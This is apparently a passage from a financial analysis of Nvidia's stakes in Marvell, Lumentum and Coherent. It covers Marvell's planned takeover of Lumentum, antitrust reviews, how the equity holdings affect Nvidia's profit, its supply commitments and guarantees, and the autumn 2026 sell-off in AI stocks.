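Marvell would also learn more about Nvidia's plans. A customer has to tell its laser supplier years in advance how bright its lasers must be, how many it wants and when. After the merger, Nvidia would be giving this information to a company that helps Amazon, Microsoft and Google design alternatives to its products. Marvell's July agreement with Google includes network interface controllers (Benzinga, 2026), which Nvidia also sells. Marvell and Lumentum could keep Nvidia's information from Marvell's chip designers, but Nvidia would have to trust them to do so.

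Marvell still has strong reasons to treat Nvidia well. Nvidia is an important customer for lasers, and losing its orders could leave expensive factories underused. Marvell also needs Nvidia's permission to build chips that connect to NVLink. If Marvell favoured other laser customers too openly, Nvidia could delay or refuse licences for future versions of NVLink Fusion, on which some of Marvell's custom chip projects may depend. The ability of each company to hurt the other may protect Nvidia's supply more than its 2.6% stake does.

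### Coherent as the alternative

*마벨, '엔비디아 픽' 루멘텀 154조원에 인수…AI 레이저 공급망 재편* (Kwon, 2026) quotes three Counterpoint Research analysts who saw the merger as a success for Marvell and a disappointment for Nvidia. Gareth Owen, one of the three, said Marvell was hedging on the move from copper to co-packaged optics by buying the laser business it lacked. Data centres will need lasers whichever optical design they adopt, so Marvell doesn't have to predict which one they will choose.

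Neil Shah thought Marvell had always wanted to be like Broadcom, its larger competitor in custom AI chips, which already makes its own lasers and network chips. In his view, Marvell had now gone further by securing a resource its competitors depend on. Counterpoint expects the combined company to offer a wider range of some optical products than Broadcom.

Michael Kanellos of Counterpoint called the result bitter for Nvidia. He predicted that Nvidia would not oppose the merger publicly but would spread its orders among more suppliers, with Coherent as the most likely alternative.

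Coherent is the obvious choice because Nvidia already owns about 4% of it and has capacity rights there too. Coherent also made faster progress than Lumentum on new indium phosphide capacity in 2026. Nvidia has more than a year before the deal closes to agree on larger orders.

Coherent can't easily replace Lumentum. Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches use Lumentum's lasers together with Coherent's silicon photonics chips, so Nvidia would need to test and approve a Coherent laser for the same job. Coherent is also short of capacity and has other customers to supply. It would have more bargaining power on price, because it would be the only one of the three big laser makers not owned by a designer of AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

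Investors don't seem to have expected a quick benefit for Coherent, whose shares fell sharply three days after the merger announcement.

### Antitrust reviews

Kwon says competition authorities, including those in the United States and China, could delay the merger. The companies seem to expect long reviews, since their timetable allows the deal to close as late as mid-2028.

Marvell and Lumentum mostly sell different parts, so the merger would remove little direct competition between them. Regulators are more likely to ask whether Marvell could use its control of scarce lasers against companies that need them. Marvell could raise prices, favor its own products, or sell lasers only to customers who also bought its chips. Kwon reports that the laser shortage could give Marvell more power over prices and so prolong the reviews.

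Marvell could try to address these concerns by promising to honour existing contracts, supply competitors on fair terms and keep customers' designs confidential. Regulators often accept such commitments when a company buys one of its industry's suppliers, though the commitments are harder to enforce than the sale of a factory. These commitments would help Nvidia almost as much as a renegotiated contract.

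Nvidia may have more influence over the merger as a customer than as a shareholder. Competition authorities usually question a company's large customers before deciding on a merger, and Nvidia could tell them its concerns privately. It could therefore press for guaranteed supplies without publicly opposing the merger, as Counterpoint expects.

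## The investments in Nvidia's accounts and share price

On 25 October 2026, Nvidia owned $109.7 billion of other companies' shares and similar stakes, about three times as much as in January. Changes in the value of these holdings affect its reported profit, often long before it sells them. Marvell, Lumentum and Coherent made up less than a tenth of the total, so even large swings in their share prices make little difference to Nvidia.

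### How a share price reaches Nvidia's profit

Buying shares doesn't reduce Nvidia's profit, but later changes in their value affect it. When those changes affect profit depends on whether the shares trade on a stock exchange.

Nvidia classifies most of its listed holdings as "marketable equity securities". At the end of each quarter it records them at fair value, which is roughly what it could sell them for that day. Any change since the previous quarter goes into "other income", which is part of net income. If Nvidia buys shares for $2 billion and they are worth $2.5 billion when the quarter ends, it reports a gain of $500 million before tax. If the shares fall to $2.2 billion in the next quarter, it reports a loss of $300 million, although they are still worth $200 million more than it paid. If it then sells them for $2.2 billion, it reports no further gain.

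Since 2018, American accounting rules have required companies to include changes in the value of most shareholdings in net income. Changes in the price of Nvidia's government bonds generally stay out of net income until Nvidia sells the bonds.

Coherent's common shares have a market price. Nvidia's preferred shares in Marvell and Lumentum don't trade, but they convert into listed shares at a known ratio, so Nvidia can value them from market prices too. Nvidia (2026) reported $10.8 billion of convertible preferred stock and unregistered warrants in public companies on 26 July, out of $47.7 billion of listed holdings. The Marvell and Lumentum stakes probably made up more than half of the $10.8 billion, since they were worth about $7 billion at August share prices.

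In July, short-term restrictions on selling covered $36.9 billion, or most, of Nvidia's listed holdings. The accounts can therefore show a large gain that Nvidia cannot collect before prices change again.

Stakes in private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are mostly "non-marketable". They have no daily price, so Nvidia records them at cost until a comparable transaction, such as a new funding round, shows a different value, or until it concludes that a stake has lost value. Private companies tend to put off raising money in a slump, so losses on these stakes could appear in Nvidia's accounts months after losses on its shares in listed companies.

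### Holdings and gains in 2026

Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026) divides the October total into $44.2 billion of marketable holdings and $65.5 billion of non-marketable ones. In January the figures were $12.9 billion and $22.3 billion. The true total may be a few billion dollars higher, because Nvidia lists some shares with longer selling restrictions under "other assets". Those shares were worth $5.0 billion in July.

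Purchases account for most of the growth in Nvidia's equity holdings. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on equities in the nine months to 25 October, compared with $4.95 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Osmonbekov. It spent slightly more, $61.2 billion, buying back its own shares. Gains on its holdings added about $25.5 billion before tax over the nine months, nearly all of it in the first six.

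The figures for the first two quarters in the table come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The adjusted earnings exclude gains and losses on equity holdings and some smaller items.

| | Quarter to 26 April | Quarter to 26 July | Quarter to 25 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $81.6 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Net income | $58.3 billion | $59.7 billion | $65.3 billion |
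| Net gains on equity holdings, before tax | $15.9 billion | $7.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Earnings per share | $2.39 | $2.46 | $2.70 |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $1.87 | $2.22 | $2.68 |
| Supply commitments at the end of the quarter | $119 billion | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Gains on shares made Nvidia's growth look slower than it was in the July quarter. Net income rose only 2% from the April quarter, because the April figure had included an unusually large gain on shares. Adjusted net income, a better guide to the chip business's performance, rose 18%.

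By the October quarter the two measures of earnings per share were almost identical. The $1.8 billion net gain included a $1 billion loss on non-marketable holdings, so the other equity holdings must have gained about $2.8 billion. The $1 billion loss came before the worst of the autumn's fall in share prices.

### How much the three supplier stakes matter

Nvidia paid $6 billion in total for its stakes in Marvell, Lumentum and Coherent. The table compares that sum with some of Nvidia's figures.

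| Nvidia's figure | Amount | $6 billion as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Equity purchases in the nine months to 25 October | $58.1 billion | 10.3% |
| Net income in the quarter to 25 October | $65.3 billion | 9.2% |
| Equity holdings on 25 October | $109.7 billion | 5.5% |
| Supply commitments on 25 October | $390 billion | 1.5% |
| Market value on 18 November | $3.7 trillion | 0.16% |

In early December the three stakes were worth about $6.9 billion, with Lumentum valued at Marvell's offer and Coherent at its 5 November share price. Nvidia was up about $1.5 billion on Marvell and down about $745 million on Coherent, while Lumentum was close to the price Nvidia had paid. The overall paper gain was less than $900 million, about what Nvidia earns in a day.

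Marvell is the largest of the three holdings and the one most likely to move Nvidia's profit. If Marvell's share price fell 30% from its early December level of $161.45 to about $113 by the end of a quarter, Nvidia would report a pre-tax loss of $1.05 billion on the holding. At a tax rate of 21%, close to the one Nvidia applied to its equity gains and other adjustments in the July quarter, the loss would reduce net income by about $830 million. That is 1.3% of the October quarter's profit, or about 3 cents of the $2.70 in earnings per share. Operating income and adjusted earnings would not change, and the shares would still be worth more than the roughly $91.84 each that Nvidia paid.

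A fall in Marvell's share price would probably lower Lumentum's too, because Marvell has agreed to pay for Lumentum with its own shares. If Lumentum fell by the same percentage, Nvidia would lose roughly another $600 million before tax, and the total loss would be about 2% of a quarter's profit after tax.

Marvell's 36% fall between 28 October and about 4 December was larger and came within Nvidia's current quarter. If the shares are still at $161.45 when the quarter ends on 31 January 2027, Nvidia will have to report a loss of roughly $2 billion on the stake, more than the net gain on all its equity holdings in the previous quarter. Few investors are likely to notice, though, because Nvidia also expects about $130 billion in revenue.

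### Is Nvidia "double exposed"?

James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that a fall in AI spending would reduce both Nvidia's chip sales and the value of the companies it had invested in. Kisner accepted that Nvidia had enough cash to make the investments, but said a cynic could accuse it of "generating their own demand".

As a rough illustration, suppose a slump cut Nvidia's quarterly revenue by a fifth and the value of all its equity holdings by 30%. The lost sales would reduce gross profit by about $17 billion a quarter, or $69 billion over a year. The holdings would lose $33 billion in value, but only once. Losses on the investments would therefore add almost half to the first year's damage, though Nvidia might record some of the losses on private companies later.

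The warning fits Nvidia's customers well, and if some of them ran short of money, Nvidia would also have to pay the bills it has guaranteed. Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for a data centre site in Ohio. OpenAI is to rent that site for 20 years and fill it with Nvidia's systems. Nvidia also owns part of OpenAI, so if OpenAI collapsed, Nvidia could lose sales and the value of its stake, and have to make payments on the leases.

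The $118 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia is very unlikely to owe all of it at once. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) explains that the support takes effect gradually as the projects are built. Nvidia expects the first part of the Ohio guarantee to begin in fiscal 2029, and its exposure will shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. A slump in 2027 would therefore reduce Nvidia's sales and the value of its shares well before most of the guarantees could cost it anything.

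Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, defended the customer investments in August, saying "our risk is limited", according to Fortune (2026). She argued that other customers could use Nvidia's systems if one partner changed its plans. This is reassuring if a single customer fails, but Kisner was describing an industry-wide slump, in which replacements would be hard to find.

Nvidia's agreements with smaller cloud companies also increase its exposure to a slump. Kress said that Nvidia guarantees to pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity, which makes banks willing to lend, and takes a cut of the rental revenue above that level. Nvidia therefore earns more from the agreements when demand is strong and pays when it is weak, which is also when its chip sales and the value of its shares fall. These commitments totalled $32 billion in the October quarter.

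For its suppliers, Nvidia's shareholdings are the smaller part of its risk. If all three March stakes fell 30% from their early December value, Nvidia would lose about $2.1 billion, compared with the $69 billion of lost gross profit in the example. If all three companies became worthless, Nvidia would lose about a tenth of one quarter's profit.

Nvidia could lose far more on its orders from suppliers than on its three stakes. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A year earlier they were $50.3 billion, according to a company statement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. If a slump left Nvidia paying for parts it couldn't use, worth 5% of the $390 billion, it would lose $19.5 billion, more than three times what it paid for the stakes.

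The commitments are also large compared with what Nvidia uses now. Its cost of sales was about $29 billion in the October quarter, so $390 billion would cover more than three years at that rate. Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). If that growth doesn't come, the commitments could become a serious burden, and as of July almost all of them were due by January 2029.

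Lasers are probably a small part of this. Memory accounted for most of the summer increase, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that the increase included an agreement with SK Hynix. Nvidia would have similar exposure to its suppliers even if it had never bought shares in Marvell, Lumentum or Coherent. Kisner's warning is therefore right about suppliers too, but mainly because of what Nvidia has promised to buy from them.

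### Funding suppliers under Colette Kress

On 12 November Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president and chief executive. The board later said it did not intend to reinstate him. Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer.

Kress strongly supported funding suppliers when Nvidia discussed its results with analysts on 17 November. She said suppliers were "working feverishly to build more" and might need capital, and she called helping them "a very great use of our capital". She was more cautious about financing customers' data centres. Her distinction makes sense given the risks, because a supplier's new factory can relieve a shortage of parts, while funding a customer makes Nvidia more dependent on that customer's success.

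Whether Nvidia will buy more shares in suppliers is less certain. Kress didn't say what form the help would take, and Nvidia could also offer advance payments, loans or larger orders. Kisner expected her to continue Huang's approach with "a little more conservatism".

Nvidia will also need cash for buybacks, which could limit future investments. Kress called returning money to shareholders a "super top priority" and intends to use the remaining $227.3 billion of Nvidia's buyback authorization by the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. That is about $45 billion a quarter, roughly twice the recent rate. In the July quarter, Nvidia returned $26 billion to shareholders, more than its free cash flow of $21.3 billion, and sold $25 billion of bonds. Free cash flow had been $48.6 billion the quarter before, so a few more $2 billion stakes would hardly strain the company, but repeating 2026's $58.1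 billion of investments while doubling buybacks would be much harder.

Huang's departure could matter more for suppliers that expanded because they trusted his forecasts. Lumentum and Coherent have purchase commitments and capacity agreements with Nvidia itself, which don't depend on who runs it. Kress said Nvidia had spoken to its suppliers and partners and that they were "all 100% behind us". According to Kerravala, she also said the supply agreements run to the end of the decade and that TSMC's leaders had visited Nvidia that week.

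### Nvidia's shares and the autumn sell-off

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn. The PHLX Semiconductor Index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. The market fell again on 4 December, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) put the Nasdaq at 24,187, slightly below its close on 5 November.

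Nvidia's shares were down about 17% for the year by 17 November, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). The company was then worth about $3.8 trillion, or a little more than $155 a share. In the quarter to 26 July, it had bought back shares at an average of about $209 each, which would value the company at about $5 trillion.

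Nvidia's share price fell even though its profits were still rising. Investors were paying about 21 times Nvidia's annualized net income at the summer price, but only 14 to 15 times by mid-November. They had apparently become less confident that such profits would last. Analysts cited by The Business Times thought Huang's departure had made Nvidia's ability to carry out its plans a bigger risk than near-term demand for AI.

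On 17 November, Nvidia reported revenue 103% higher than a year earlier. Both its revenue and its forecast for the next quarter beat analysts' estimates, and its shares rose nearly 4% in after-hours trading, adding about $150 billion in market value. The rise doesn't seem to have lasted, since Osmonbekov gives a market value of $3.7 trillion for the next day, though both values are rounded.

The three supplier stakes can explain almost none of these movements. Nvidia's market value fell by about $1.3 trillion between the summer and mid-November, and the stakes would have accounted for about 0.5% of that if all three had become worthless. All $109.7 billion of Nvidia's equity holdings was worth only 3% of its market value. Investors may still have worried that the holdings were a sign that some customers could not afford Nvidia's chips without its help, but that concern doesn't apply to its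 suppliers.

The stakes also explain little of the fall in the suppliers' own shares. The worries that Reuters described were about the companies that build and use data centres, and they would have lowered the suppliers' shares even if Nvidia had owned none.

The investments could still affect Nvidia's share price by helping it ship more products. If better access to parts let Nvidia sell 1% more in a quarter like its most recent one, its gross profit would rise by about $870 million, as much as its paper gain on the three stakes by early December. But Lumentum's new factory won't bring in revenue until 2028, so any benefit in 2026 came from Nvidia's claim on the output of existing plants. Nvidia has not published figures that would let investors measure that benefit.
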